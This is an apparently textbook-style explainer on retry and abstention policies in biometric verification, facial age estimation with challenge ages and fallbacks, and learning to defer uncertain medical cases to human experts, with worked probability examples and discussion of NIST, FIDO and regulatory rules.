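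On these figures, allowing three attempts triples the FAR but cuts the FRR by a factor of 400. The operator could set a stricter threshold to bring the FAR back to 1 in 10,000. Even if that doubled the FNMR to 10%, the gate would turn away only one genuine user in 1,000 after three attempts, compared with one in 20 after a single attempt at the old threshold.

Some attempts produce no usable sample. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, explain that any mixture of failures to acquire and false non-matches over the permitted attempts adds up to a false rejection. An impostor needs both a usable sample and a false match. If *a* is the share of attempts that fail to acquire a sample, the formulas become

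FRR = [*a* + (1 − *a*) × FNMR]ⁿ

FAR = 1 − [1 − (1 − *a*) × FMR]ⁿ

If *a* is 2%, the FRR over three attempts rises from 0.0125% to 0.033%, while the FAR hardly changes. This assumes that a failed capture counts as an attempt. If it doesn't, an impostor can always get the full number of comparisons, and the simpler formula for the FAR applies.

### Why failures cluster

The formula for the FRR is usually far too optimistic, because some people fail much more often than others. Suppose 2% of users always fail, perhaps because their fingerprints have worn away, and the other 98% fail 3.06% of the time. The FNMR for single attempts is still 5%. After three attempts, however, the FRR is

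2% + 98% × (3.06%)³ = 2.003%

The 2% error rate is 160 times the 0.0125% expected if attempts were independent. A few retries help almost everyone who can benefit from retrying, and further attempts don't help the rest.

More generally, let *q* be a particular user's chance of failing an attempt. If that user's attempts are otherwise independent, the FRR is the average of *q*ⁿ over all users. With more than one attempt, this average is higher than the *n*th power of the average *q*, unless everyone has the same *q*.

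Clustering shows up in the failure rate at each successive attempt, which would stay at 5% if the attempts were independent. For 100,000 users, the example gives these figures:

| Attempt | Users who make it | Users who fail it | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 4,999 | 5% |
| Second | 4,999 | 2,092 | 42% |
| Third | 2,092 | 2,003 | 96% |

An operator who counted failures in the gate's log would find 9,094 in 107,091 attempts, or 8.5%, but only 5% of users fail the first time and 2% fail altogether. Mansfield and Wayman recommend averaging over users because an average over attempts gives extra weight to people who use the system often and to those who need several tries.

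*How Unique Is a Face* (2021) describes "Doddington's zoo", a set of researchers' nicknames for different kinds of users. Sheep are easy to recognise, goats are difficult to recognise, lambs are easy for others to imitate, and wolves are good at imitating others. The 2% in the example are extreme goats. But a sheep may also fail several times in a row if a temporary problem, such as a wet finger or low sun on the gate, persists between attempts.

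Clustering has the opposite effect on impostors. Suppose false matches happen only between people who look very alike, and always happen between those people. An impostor who fails once will keep failing, so the FAR stays at 1 in 10,000 however many attempts the gate permits. The FAR cannot exceed *n* × FMR however the attempts are related, provided the impostors are typical of those in the test. This excludes a thief who has picked a victim with a similar face. An impostor at a fingerprint reader can present a different finger each time, which probably makes the attempts closer to independent.

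The formulas for independent attempts therefore overstate how much retries help genuine users, and this error can be very large. If anything, they also overstate the danger from ordinary impostors, but by at most a factor of *n*.

### Fingerprint retries in India

Some of the best evidence on clustering comes from Aadhaar, India's national identity system. In March 2012, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, reported on fingerprint accuracy in trials with about 50,000 people. According to The Statesman, the report put accuracy over up to three attempts at 96.5% with a person's best finger and 99.3% with two fingers.

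Results from 14 of the better scanners in UIDAI's trials separate the effect of retrying from the effect of a second finger. These are the shares of genuine users who were unsuccessful, at a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Fingers used | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best finger | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Two best fingers | 1.5% (estimate) | 0.7% |

If attempts with the best finger had been independent, only 0.012% of users would have failed all three. The actual figure was about 200 times higher, and half of those who failed the first attempt also failed the next two. Part of the gap could come from a stricter threshold, which the testers would have needed if they held the false accept rate at 1 in 10,000 for the whole series of three rather than for one attempt. But that is unlikely to explain a factor of 200.

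These rates also apply only to the roughly 98% of people whose fingerprints were good enough for verification. Including the others would have made the clustering stronger. An invented figure of 2% who always fail may be close to the truth for fingerprints in India, though the share might well be lower in a population that does less manual labour.

Using a second finger at the first attempt helped more than retrying the best finger twice. But the two fingers did not fail independently. If they had, far fewer than 1.5% would have been unsuccessful. The same work may wear down both fingers, and the same scanner captures both.

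Failures were more common in everyday use. In 2018, UIDAI's chief executive told India's Supreme Court that 12% of authentications for government services failed, according to Biometric Update's *aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent*. UIDAI counted an authentication as successful even if it took several attempts on the same day. If people made three independent attempts, each attempt would have to fail about half the time to leave 12% unsuccessful. Some people were probably failing repeatedly, though the figure may also include failures unrelated to fingerprints.

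The Indian School of Business' *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* describes repeated authentication failures among people collecting food rations. The error messages did not distinguish a dirty scanner from a badly placed finger or a poor image, so people could not tell what to change. The study recommends clearer messages and suggests requiring a check of which finger works best for each person.

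Some operators made matters worse by retrying only the thumb. In *Circular No 09 of 2020*, UIDAI reminded them that they could use any of the ten fingers and advised trying another after a failure. The circular lists badly placed fingers, worn fingerprints and poor enrolment images among the causes of failure. A second attempt with the same thumb can correct the placement, but not a worn print or a poor enrolment image.

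### Which results should lead to a retry

The gate in these examples gives everyone another attempt until they match or run out of tries. With two thresholds, it could instead end the transaction as soon as a score falls below the lower one, and offer another attempt only after an undecided result. Suppose single attempts have these outcomes:

| User | Accepted | Undecided | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
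| Genuine | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Impostor | 0.01% | 1% | 98.99% |

Suppose also that attempts are independent and that the gate allows three. Anyone whose case is still undecided after the third attempt goes to a fallback and counts here as not accepted.

If the gate retries after every result except a match, a genuine user is rejected only after missing three times in a row. The chance of each miss is 7%, so the FRR is 0.07³, or 0.034%. The FAR is 1 − 0.9999³, or 0.03%.

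If the gate retries only after an undecided result, a user needs one undecided result to reach the second attempt and two to reach the third. Let *A* be the chance of acceptance at each attempt and *u* the chance of an undecided result. The chance of acceptance over three attempts is then

*A* + *uA* + *u*²*A* = *A* × (1 + *u* + *u*²)

The probability of acceptance for genuine users is 0.93 × 1.0636, or 98.9%, so the FRR is 1.1%. For impostors, the probability of acceptance is 0.0001 × 1.0101, or just over 0.01%.

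| When the gate retries | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| After any result except a match | 0.030% | 0.034% |
| Only after an undecided result | 0.010% | 1.1% |

Retrying only after undecided results keeps the FAR almost constant, however many attempts the gate permits. As the number of attempts grows, the FAR approaches *A*/(1 − *u*), which is 0.0101%. Under the other policy, it would reach 1% after 100 attempts. The FAR stays this low only if impostors rarely get an undecided result. If half of their attempts were undecided, the FAR could reach 0.02%, so a wide undecided band makes retries riskier.

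If attempts are independent, retrying after every failure is still the better policy. The operator can bring the policy's FAR back to 0.01% by setting a stricter acceptance threshold. Even if the stricter threshold cut the share of genuine users accepted at each attempt from 93% to 90%, the FRR would be 0.1%, a tenth of the other policy's.

Clustering can reverse that conclusion. Suppose the 1% of genuine attempts that end in denial all come from the same 1% of users, whom the gate denies every time. The other 99% are never denied, and have a 6.06% chance of an undecided result at each attempt. Both policies then have the same FRR:

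1% + 99% × (6.06%)³ = 1.02%

In this case, retrying after a denial triples the FAR and helps no genuine users. Real systems fall somewhere between the two cases. To find out where a given system falls, a tester can ask genuine volunteers to try again after a denial and count how many then match.

### Adding up the evidence

Both policies waste information because the gate discards each score before it takes the next picture. Two scores just short of acceptance are stronger evidence than either one alone. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, combines the scores.

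For each attempt, the system calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among genuine users than among impostors. It multiplies the ratios from all the attempts so far and compares the product with two thresholds. If α is the target FAR and β the target FRR, the rule is to

- accept if the product is at least (1 − β)/α
- deny if the product is at most β/(1 − α)
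- ask for another attempt if it lies in between.

*DKVE* (2026), a paper on encrypted messaging, gives the same rule in logarithms, so the system adds the evidence instead of multiplying it. In *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022), the middle option between accepting and rejecting is to collect more data and decide later, which gives the test a reject option at every step.

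For a FAR of 0.01% and an FRR of 1%, the thresholds are 9,900 and about 0.01. A genuine user is at least 9,900 times as likely as an impostor to produce any series of scores that reaches the upper threshold and leads to acceptance. An impostor's chance of acceptance is therefore at most 1/9,900 of a genuine user's, and so no more than 0.0101%. The same argument at the lower threshold limits the FRR to just over 1%.

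The next table compares this test with a gate that applies the same two thresholds to each attempt separately.

| Likelihood ratios of two attempts | Each attempt separately | Product | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, then 60 | Undecided twice | 12,000 | Accept |
| 0.1, then 0.05 | Undecided twice | 0.005 | Deny |
| 200, then 0.005 | Undecided, then denied | 1 | Try again |

The third user had one good score and one very bad one, perhaps because they turned away from the camera. The combined test gives them another chance, while the other gate denies them on the second score alone.

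*The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations* (2012) notes that, for given error rates, Wald's test needs the fewest attempts on average when the system must choose between two fully specified explanations of the data. Suppose the scores of genuine users and impostors follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. A test with a fixed number of measurements needs 37 to reach the target rates above. Wald's test needs about 18 on average for genuine users and 9 for impostors, or slightly more because the total usually overshoots the threshold. Taking 37 pictures at a gate would be impractical, but a system that recognises people by their typing could easily collect that many measurements.

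The savings are averages, so an individual transaction can take much longer. An operator who caps the number of attempts needs a rule for cases that are still undecided after the last one.

Correlated scores are a more serious problem. Multiplying the ratios assumes that each attempt provides independent evidence. In the earlier example, 6% of genuine attempts and 1% of impostor attempts were undecided, so an undecided result has a likelihood ratio of 6. Six in a row give 46,656, which is above the threshold of 9,900. A gate that recorded only those three outcomes would therefore accept someone after six undecided attempts. A traveller carrying an identical twin's passport could plausibly get in this way.

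To avoid this, the designer can measure how often genuine users and impostors produce whole series of scores, instead of multiplying the ratios for single scores. If the second score nearly always repeats the first, the ratio for the pair stays close to 6.

Another solution is to collect different evidence. *Serial fusion of multi-modal biometric systems* (2024) models a system that takes a second biometric when the first score falls between two thresholds. Suppose the gate takes a fingerprint from travellers whose face scores are undecided, and the fingerprint check wrongly fails 5% of genuine users. The FRR is then 1% + 6% × 5%, or 1.3%. If those travellers' faces always gave undecided scores, retrying the face would leave the full 6% undecided, and the FRR would be 7%. The fingerprint check doesn't help the 1% of genuine users whom the gate denies on their first face score, because they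 never reach it.

### The cost of another attempt

The rules for abstaining that start from costs need a figure for C_R, the cost of an abstention. When an abstention leads to another attempt, this cost depends on what may happen next:

C_R = cost of one more attempt + expected cost of what follows

In the earlier gate example, a false accept costs 1,000, a wrongful denial costs 20 and another look costs 1. Here, an officer can also check the user at a cost of 5 and is always right. If half of all users are impostors, an undecided first result raises the odds that the user is genuine from 1:1 to 6:1. The average cost at that point would be 143 for accepting the user, 17 for denying them and 5 for calling the officer.

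With a second and final look, and outcomes independent of the first, the gate would face these costs:

| Result of the second look | Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Accept | 1/7 × 0.01% × 1,000 = 0.01 |
| Undecided | Call the officer | 5.3% × 5 = 0.26 |
| Non-match | Deny | 6/7 × 1% × 20 = 0.17 |

These add up to 0.45, so C_R is 1.45 and another look has the lowest expected loss. If the airport had no officer, the gate would have to deny anyone with two undecided results, and C_R would rise to 2.2. If a second picture were certain to give another undecided result, C_R would be 1 + 5 = 6, and the gate should call the officer straight away. For transactions that allow more attempts, the designer can work backwards from the last one in the same way.

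The best response to an undecided result also depends on the share of impostors among users. If only one user in 1,000 is an impostor, the odds after an undecided result are almost 6,000 to 1 that the user is genuine. Accepting then has an expected loss of 0.17, which is less than the loss from asking for another look.

### Official limits on attempts

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's rules for logging in to US government services online. A biometric system must have a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group, and its false non-match rate should be below 5%. NIST expects retries to resolve many false non-matches, and gives this as a reason designers usually choose a threshold with a low false match rate.

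The guidelines limit the number of consecutive failures, with higher limits for systems that have presentation attack detection (PAD), a check that the sensor is reading a live person. The last three rows of the table assume an FMR of exactly 1 in 10,000 and independent attempts.

| | Without PAD | With PAD |
|---|---|---|
| Failures before delays begin | 5 | 10 |
| Delay before each further attempt | At least 30 seconds | At least 30 seconds |
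| Overall limit on consecutive failures | 50 | 100 |
| Impostor's chance before delays begin | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Impostor's chance within the overall limit | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |
| Minimum total delay before reaching that limit | 22.5 minutes | 45 minutes |

At the overall limit, the system must switch off biometric login and offer another method, if the user has one set up. Agencies may set lower limits and, judging by the figures, some probably should. A 45-minute delay would do little to deter a thief who has already stolen a phone. NIST permits more attempts with PAD because PAD makes spoofing harder, but PAD does nothing against an impostor who presents their own live face, and the higher limit doubles that impostor's chance of success.

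The limits also apply only to consecutive failures, so a successful login resets the count. A relative with daily access to the phone could make a few attempts between the owner's logins without reaching the limit.

For most other login methods, NIST permits up to 100 consecutive failures. An attacker who guesses a six-digit code 100 times has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, compared with 1 in 100 for the same number of biometric attempts. NIST accepts this difference partly because it permits biometrics only with a physical device, such as a phone or a security key, which the attacker would also need. Users must always have an alternative to biometrics, so that people whom the biometric check would reject every time can still log in.

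An attacker can get around a limit on attempts per account by trying many accounts. Durbet and Lafourcade (2024), in *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security*, compare this to password spraying, in which attackers make a few guesses against each of many users. With an FMR of 1 in 10,000, one attempt on each of 10,000 accounts has a 63% chance of producing at least one match, if the attempts are independent. Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparing biometrics on the user's own device because attacks on a central system could do damage on a larger scale.

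The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in without passwords, measures whole transactions instead. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) lets the vendor decide how many attempts make up a transaction and how long it may last, though it should not exceed 30 seconds. The FRR includes transactions in which every attempt failed to acquire a sample. The FAR leaves out failures to acquire because the laboratory calculates it from stored samples.

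Certification comes in four levels. Levels 1+ and 2+ require a FAR below 0.01% and an FRR below 5% in a laboratory test with 245 subjects. Levels 1 and 2 require only 1% and 7% in a test with 25 subjects, but the vendor must also document a FAR of at most 0.01% and an FRR of at most 5% from its own tests. (One passage in the requirements assigns the stricter FAR limit to levels 2 and 2+ instead. That is probably a mistake, since 25 people form only 300 pairs, far too few to establish a rate of 1 in 10,000.)

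NIST and FIDO use the same two numbers, 0.01% and 5%, but NIST applies them to single attempts and FIDO to whole transactions. A phone with an FMR of 0.01% that allows three attempts per transaction meets NIST's limit, but its FAR could be as high as 0.03%, three times what FIDO's stricter levels permit. FIDO is more lenient about false rejections, since with three independent attempts, each could fail 36% of the time and the FRR would still be below 5%.

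A FIDO certificate doesn't cap the total number of attempts, either. The requirements give the example of a device that permits five transactions before switching to a PIN or another fallback. If each transaction has a FAR of 0.01% and allows three attempts, an impostor gets up to 15 attempts and has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being accepted.

Clustering also makes these tests less reliable. If 2% of users always fail, a test with 25 randomly chosen people has a 60% chance of including none of them. The measured FRR would then be close to zero, although the true rate is 2%. Asking each person to complete ten transactions would not help, because the test would still include nobody who always fails. Mansfield and Wayman likewise warn that ten samples from each of 100 people are worth less than one sample from each of 1,000. A test with 245 people would almost certainly include someone who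 always fails. However, FIDO lets laboratories count up to four fingers of one person as separate subjects, and someone with one worn fingerprint may well have four worn fingerprints.

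## Sending borderline cases to a second check: facial age estimation

A website that must keep out under-18s can use software to estimate visitors' ages from selfies. If a visitor looks as if they could be 17 or 19, a second selfie seldom helps, because it shows the same face. Age-check systems therefore usually require a different kind of proof, such as an identity document.

Unlike face recognition, facial age estimation needs only one picture and doesn't identify anyone. A neural network learns from photographs of people whose ages are known, then estimates the age of each new face. NIST tests such software on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues published the first results in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024).

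### The challenge age

Age estimates are often wrong by two or three years, so a service that admitted everyone with an estimate of 18 or more would let in many 17-year-olds. Services instead set a higher threshold, called the challenge age, which is often 25 when the legal limit is 18. They admit visitors whose estimate is at or above the challenge age and send everyone else to a second check.

This is a reject option with only one automatic decision. The software can accept a visitor or abstain, but it never denies anyone. That makes sense when a wrongful denial does much more harm than a document check. Hanaoka and colleagues define two error rates for this arrangement:

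- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people under the legal limit whose estimate is at or above the challenge age.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people at or over the legal limit whose estimate is below the challenge age.

A false negative here is an abstention, because the adult can still get in by passing the second check. Some photographs also yield no estimate. NIST (2026) calls the share of such images the failure to process rate, and it is usually close to zero. In an August 2025 update covering 33 algorithms, Hanaoka and colleagues report one exception, software from Jumio that gave no estimate for 4.3% of the border photographs of 18- to 24-year-olds. Even though it rejected those photographs, its average error on the rest was 5.6 years, the second highest of the 33.

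### How the threshold divides people

Suppose age estimates are normally distributed around the true age with a standard deviation of 3 years. A 17-year-old then passes a challenge age of 25 only if the estimate is at least 8 years too high. That is 2.67 standard deviations above the true age, which happens about 0.4% of the time. The other figures below come from the same calculation.

| Challenge age | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds sent on | 25-year-olds sent on | 30-year-olds sent on |
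|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (no buffer) | 37% | 25% | 1% | 0.003% |
| 22 | 4.8% | 75% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% | 50% | 4.8% |
| 28 | 0.01% | 99.6% | 84% | 25% |

Raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 keeps out about 440 more of every 10,000 17-year-olds. Raising it again to 28 keeps out only 37 more, but it sends another 2,000 of every 10,000 30-year-olds to the second check.

A service could also add a lower threshold and turn away visitors who look very young. Only visitors with estimates between the two thresholds would then get the second check. With a lower threshold of 10, the software would wrongly deny about 0.4% of 18-year-olds. The usual policy has no lower threshold, so even a child with an estimated age of 8 can try the second check.

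### Why another selfie seldom helps

Hanaoka and colleagues ran the first six algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. The pictures are unusually consistent in pose and distance, yet estimates changed by 1.6 to 2.9 years on average from one picture to the next, depending on the algorithm. All six overestimated Kalina's age, typically by around five years, and this error often persisted across the whole period. Taking another selfie can change the estimate but does little to correct such a persistent error.

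To see how much a retry might help, suppose the standard deviation of 3 years comes from two sources. The estimates for each person have a lasting error, with a standard deviation of 2.6 years across the population, and each picture adds a separate error with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Averaging an unlimited number of selfies would remove only the second source. The service could then lower its challenge age from 25 to about 24 and still let through 0.4% of 17-year-olds, but nearly all 20-year-olds would still need a document.

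Accepting the highest of several estimates would be worse than averaging them. A 17-year-old whom the software tends to take for 22 has a 2.3% chance of passing with one selfie, but a 21% chance with the highest of ten. Users can also change the picture deliberately. In a one-minute video of a NIST researcher, the estimates shifted when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

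Kalina is only one person, and NIST's evaluation excludes live sessions in which someone can try again, so the split between lasting and temporary errors could be quite different in the wider population.

### Progress in NIST's tests

NIST's main test of a "Challenge 25" policy measures the share of 17-year-olds whose age is estimated at 25 or more. It averages this rate over both sexes and six regions of birth, which hides large differences between groups. The lowest rate in the first results was 4.7%. It had fallen to 2.4% by October 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. It was 1.7% in NIST's report of 15 May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

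| Report | Lowest false positive rate at age 17 | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 4.7% ± 1.7 | Incode |
| October 2024 | 2.4% ± 1.1 | Idemia |
| August 2025 | 1.9% | Idemia |
| May 2026 | 1.7% ± 1.0 | Dermalog |

Most of the improvement came in the first few months. The change since October 2024 is smaller than the stated uncertainty, and the lowest of many uncertain measurements is probably low partly by luck. NIST has since updated the results, most recently on 29 July 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining facial age estimation*. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that algorithm rankings change with the threshold, the ages that matter most, the demographic groups and the image resolution, so no single algorithm is best for every purpose.

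The early gains in the false positive rate came from more than giving everyone a lower age, which would have the same effect as raising the challenge age. Incode's 2024 algorithm needed a challenge age of 28 to reduce the rate to 1.5%, and it then sent 18.4% of adults to the second check. Idemia's 2025 algorithm achieved 1.9% at a challenge age of 25 and sent 14.0% of adults to the second check.

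The average size of the errors is a poor guide to these rates because it doesn't show how many errors are large overestimates. In the August 2025 results, an Innovatrics algorithm had an average error of 2.3 years on office portraits of 18- to 24-year-olds, compared with 2.6 for Idemia's. But it let through 4.8% of 17-year-olds, two and a half times Idemia's rate. Large overestimates may also be more common than a normal distribution implies, which would help explain why even the lowest measured rates are well above the 0.4% in the worked example.

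The best rates also come from clear portraits taken in immigration offices. On webcam pictures from border crossings, the first six algorithms let through between 13% and 33% of 17-year-olds, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST*. A selfie taken in a dim bedroom may be more like the webcam pictures than the portraits.

The rate also rises steeply with age. These are the shares of people who passed without a second check when Hanaoka and colleagues tested Idemia's 2025 algorithm on office portraits:

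| True age | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge age 25 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Challenge age 28 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.3% |

With a legal limit of 18, the last three columns show adults who avoided the second check. For alcohol in most of the United States, where the limit is 21, all seven columns show errors. One in ten 20-year-olds would pass without a second check at a challenge age of 25, so a shop there needs a higher challenge age.

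Changing the threshold by even one year can affect how many minors pass. Unissey's 2024 software estimated age in whole years, and its yes-or-no function passed only people whose estimate was above the challenge age. A challenge age of 25 therefore required an estimate of at least 26, which reduced the share of boys aged 14 to 17 who passed from 10.7% to 6.1%.

Hanaoka and colleagues also combine the rates for different ages into a measure they call ineffectiveness. They meant to give 17-year-olds the most weight because they assume older teenagers are more likely to try to get in. However, the exponent in the printed formula has the wrong sign, and the published figures match the rates for each age only if the calculation had the same error. With that error, a 14-year-old gets about 20 times the weight of a 17-year-old. For Yoti's 2024 algorithm at a challenge age of 25, the published figure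 is 2.9%, which Rijo repeats, but the intended weights would give about 9%.

### How many adults need the second check

The matching measure for adults, which Hanaoka and colleagues call inconvenience, is the average false negative rate over ages 18 to 71, with every age counting equally. Even a perfect estimator would have an inconvenience of 13% at a challenge age of 25. It would correctly estimate that everyone aged 18 to 24 is younger than 25 and send them all to the second check, and those are 7 of the 54 ages.

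| Challenge age | Perfect estimator | Idemia, 2025 | Yoti, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 7.4% | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| 25 | 13.0% | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| 28 | 18.5% | 19.4% | 13.7% |
| 31 | 24.1% | 25.1% | 19.9% |

Idemia's algorithm sends only about one percentage point more adults to a second check than a perfect algorithm would. Yoti's older algorithm sends fewer than a perfect one because it overestimates the ages of many young adults. It also overestimates the ages of some minors, and 11% of 17-year-olds passed at a challenge age of 25. Better software can therefore do little to reduce the number of second checks at a fixed challenge age. It mainly lets the service lower the challenge age without admitting more minors.

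These percentages assume equal numbers of visitors of every age from 18 to 71. If half of a site's adult visitors are under 25, even a perfect estimator with a challenge age of 25 would send that half to the second check.

### What makes a fallback tolerable

The second check makes mistakes too. Let *e* be the share of minors sent to it who get through, perhaps with an older sibling's document. The share of minors who get in overall is then

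FPR + (1 − FPR) × *e*

If *e* is 5%, the 17-year-olds in the worked example would get in 9.5% of the time with a challenge age of 22, 5.4% with 25 and 5.0% with 28. Once the estimator's false positive rate is well below *e*, raising the challenge age does almost nothing to keep minors out, and the service would do better to improve the fallback.

How easily a minor can pass the second check depends on its type. A credit card check may show that the card belongs to an adult, but not who is entering the number. Matching a selfie to the photograph on an identity document makes it harder for a minor to use someone else's document, but face recognition can produce false matches and false non-matches.

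The fallback also reduces privacy. A service can estimate an age and delete the picture at once, whereas an identity document usually reveals a name and an exact date of birth. Because of the buffer, this mainly affects young adults who are entitled to enter but look too young to pass. Hanaoka and colleagues mention another option, in which the service compares the visitor's face with a photograph from an earlier session in which their age had been verified. The visitor would not have to show a document every time, but the service would have to keep a photograph or other biometric data.

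Some adults have no suitable document or refuse to show one. If this is true of 10% of the adults sent to the second check, a challenge age of 25 in the worked example shuts out 9.5% of 20-year-olds and 0.5% of 30-year-olds. Raising the challenge age to 28 increases the share of 30-year-olds shut out to 2.5%. A service can reduce these figures by offering several ways to prove age.

The UK's rules allow this. In January 2025, the communications regulator Ofcom listed the methods it considers capable of being "highly effective" under the Online Safety Act. Rijo reports that the list includes facial age estimation, photo-ID matching, credit card checks, checks with a bank or mobile network, digital identity services and estimates based on an email address. A service could therefore start with a selfie and offer several of the other methods as fallbacks. Asking visitors to state their own age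 does not qualify.

Australia's Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024 sets a minimum age of 16 for accounts on many social media platforms from December 2025. As passed, it restricts the fallback by forbidding platforms to collect government-issued identity documents to check age unless they also offer a reasonable alternative. NIST's login rules, by contrast, require an alternative to the biometric check.

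An age limit of 16 makes both steps harder. According to Rijo, Ofcom has noted that far fewer products can distinguish a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than can distinguish adults from minors. The best of NIST's first six algorithms needed a challenge age of 21 to let through no more than 5% of 15-year-olds, and 25 to let through no more than 1%. At a challenge age of 21, even a perfect estimator would send every user aged 16 to 20 to the second check. A credit card check would not help the 16- and 17-year-olds among them, who are too young to have their own card.

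## Passing uncertain cases to a human expert

When medical software abstains, it usually passes the case to a specialist, who also makes mistakes. Deferral therefore reduces errors only if the specialist does better than the software on those cases.

### The error of the whole system

If *c* is the coverage, the share of cases that the machine decides, then

system error = *c* × machine's error rate on the cases it keeps + (1 − *c*) × human's error rate on the deferred cases

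If the machine decided everything, its own error rate on the deferred cases would replace the human's in the second term. Deferral therefore changes the system error by

(1 − *c*) × (human's error rate on the deferred cases − machine's error rate on the same cases)

Suppose that software reads 1,000 scans and defers 200 of them. The table shows how many errors the software and two doctors would each make if they read all the scans.

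| Reader | Errors on the 800 kept scans | Errors on the 200 deferred scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Doctor A | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Doctor B | 2 | 46 | 48 |

Deferring to doctor A leaves 10 + 24 = 34 errors, which cuts the error rate from 5% to 3.4%. Deferring to doctor B leaves 56 errors and raises the rate to 5.6%, even though doctor B is more accurate overall. Doctor B's strength is in easy scans, which the software already handles well. Giving doctor B the easy scans and leaving the hard ones to the software would reduce the total to 42 errors.

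The selective risk is 1.25% with either doctor, so it cannot show whether deferral is helping. To find out, a clinic can record the answer the software would have given on each deferred case, then compare both that answer and the doctor's with the eventual diagnosis.

Software can improve results even if it is worse than the human on average. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a retrospective test on screening mammograms (breast X-rays). The software alone detected 84.6% of cancers, and the average radiologist detected 87.2%. When the software cleared the scans it was confident were normal and assisted the radiologist with the rest, together they detected 89.8%. The combination also raised fewer false alarms than either alone.

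### Comparing the machine with the expert

Chow's rule charges the same penalty for every abstention. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that penalty with the expert's own loss on each case, and called the approach learning to defer. With *r* equal to 1 if the system defers a case and 0 if it doesn't, the system is trained to minimise the average of

(1 − *r*) × machine's loss + *r* × expert's loss

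If each error counts as 1, this average is the system error from the formula above. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule for this setting. Let *m* be the probability of the most likely class, as in Chow's rule, and *q* the probability that the expert is right about cases like the current one. The system should defer when *q* is at least as high as *m*.

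This rule does not account for the expert's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a more general cost of deferral, α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β, where β is a fixed penalty for consulting the expert. With α = 1, deferring has the lower expected cost when *q* − *m* is greater than β. Here are three invented skin cases with β set to 5 percentage points.

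| Case | Software's chance of being right (*m*) | Doctor's chance of being right (*q*) | Gain from deferring | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 98% | 99% | 1 point | Keep |
| Rash the doctor knows well | 85% | 97% | 12 points | Defer |
| Melanoma without pigment | 65% | 55% | −10 points | Keep |

Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.1 would abstain on both the rash and the melanoma. With learning to defer, the model classifies the melanoma itself because the doctor is even more likely to misdiagnose it. Madras and colleagues also use this example. The model's diagnosis is only the better of two poor options, and a clinic might prefer a biopsy to either.

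If the expert is equally accurate on every case, *q* is constant and the rule becomes Chow's again, with a penalty of (1 − *q*) + β. Madras and colleagues prove this equivalence for a more general loss. In practice, *q* varies, partly because experts have information that the software lacks. A doctor can feel the mole or ask how long it has been there, so *q* may be high even when the photograph is useless.

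### Training the software and the rule together

To estimate *q*, developers need past cases with both the true answer and the expert's decision. They could train a classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two confidence scores. Mozannar and Sontag show that this approach can fail when the classifier is too simple to learn the whole task.

Suppose an expert is always right about 600 of 1,000 patients but right only half the time about the other 400. A simple classifier trained on all the patients is wrong about 20% of each group. The system defers the 600 to the expert and makes 80 errors on the 400 it keeps. If the classifier had learned only from the 400, it might have been wrong about 5% of them, or 20 patients. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets the classifier specialise in the patients it keeps. But it may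 then do badly on the other 600 if the expert is unavailable.

Joint training needs a substitute for the system error, because a count of errors changes in jumps and gives a neural network no gradual path to follow. Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the network's ordinary class outputs and use softmax to turn them all into shares. The loss for a training case is then

−log(share of the true class) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer")

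The loss rewards the network for answering correctly, and also for deferring when the expert was right. When the expert was wrong, only the reward for answering correctly remains, so the network learns to answer the case itself.

With ideal training, the classes' shares are proportional to their probabilities, and the share for "defer" is proportional to *q*, the probability that the expert is right. If the two classes have probabilities of 70% and 30% and the expert is right 90% of the time, the shares are 37%, 16% and 47%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system defers. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 44%, 19% and 38%, and the system would choose the first class.

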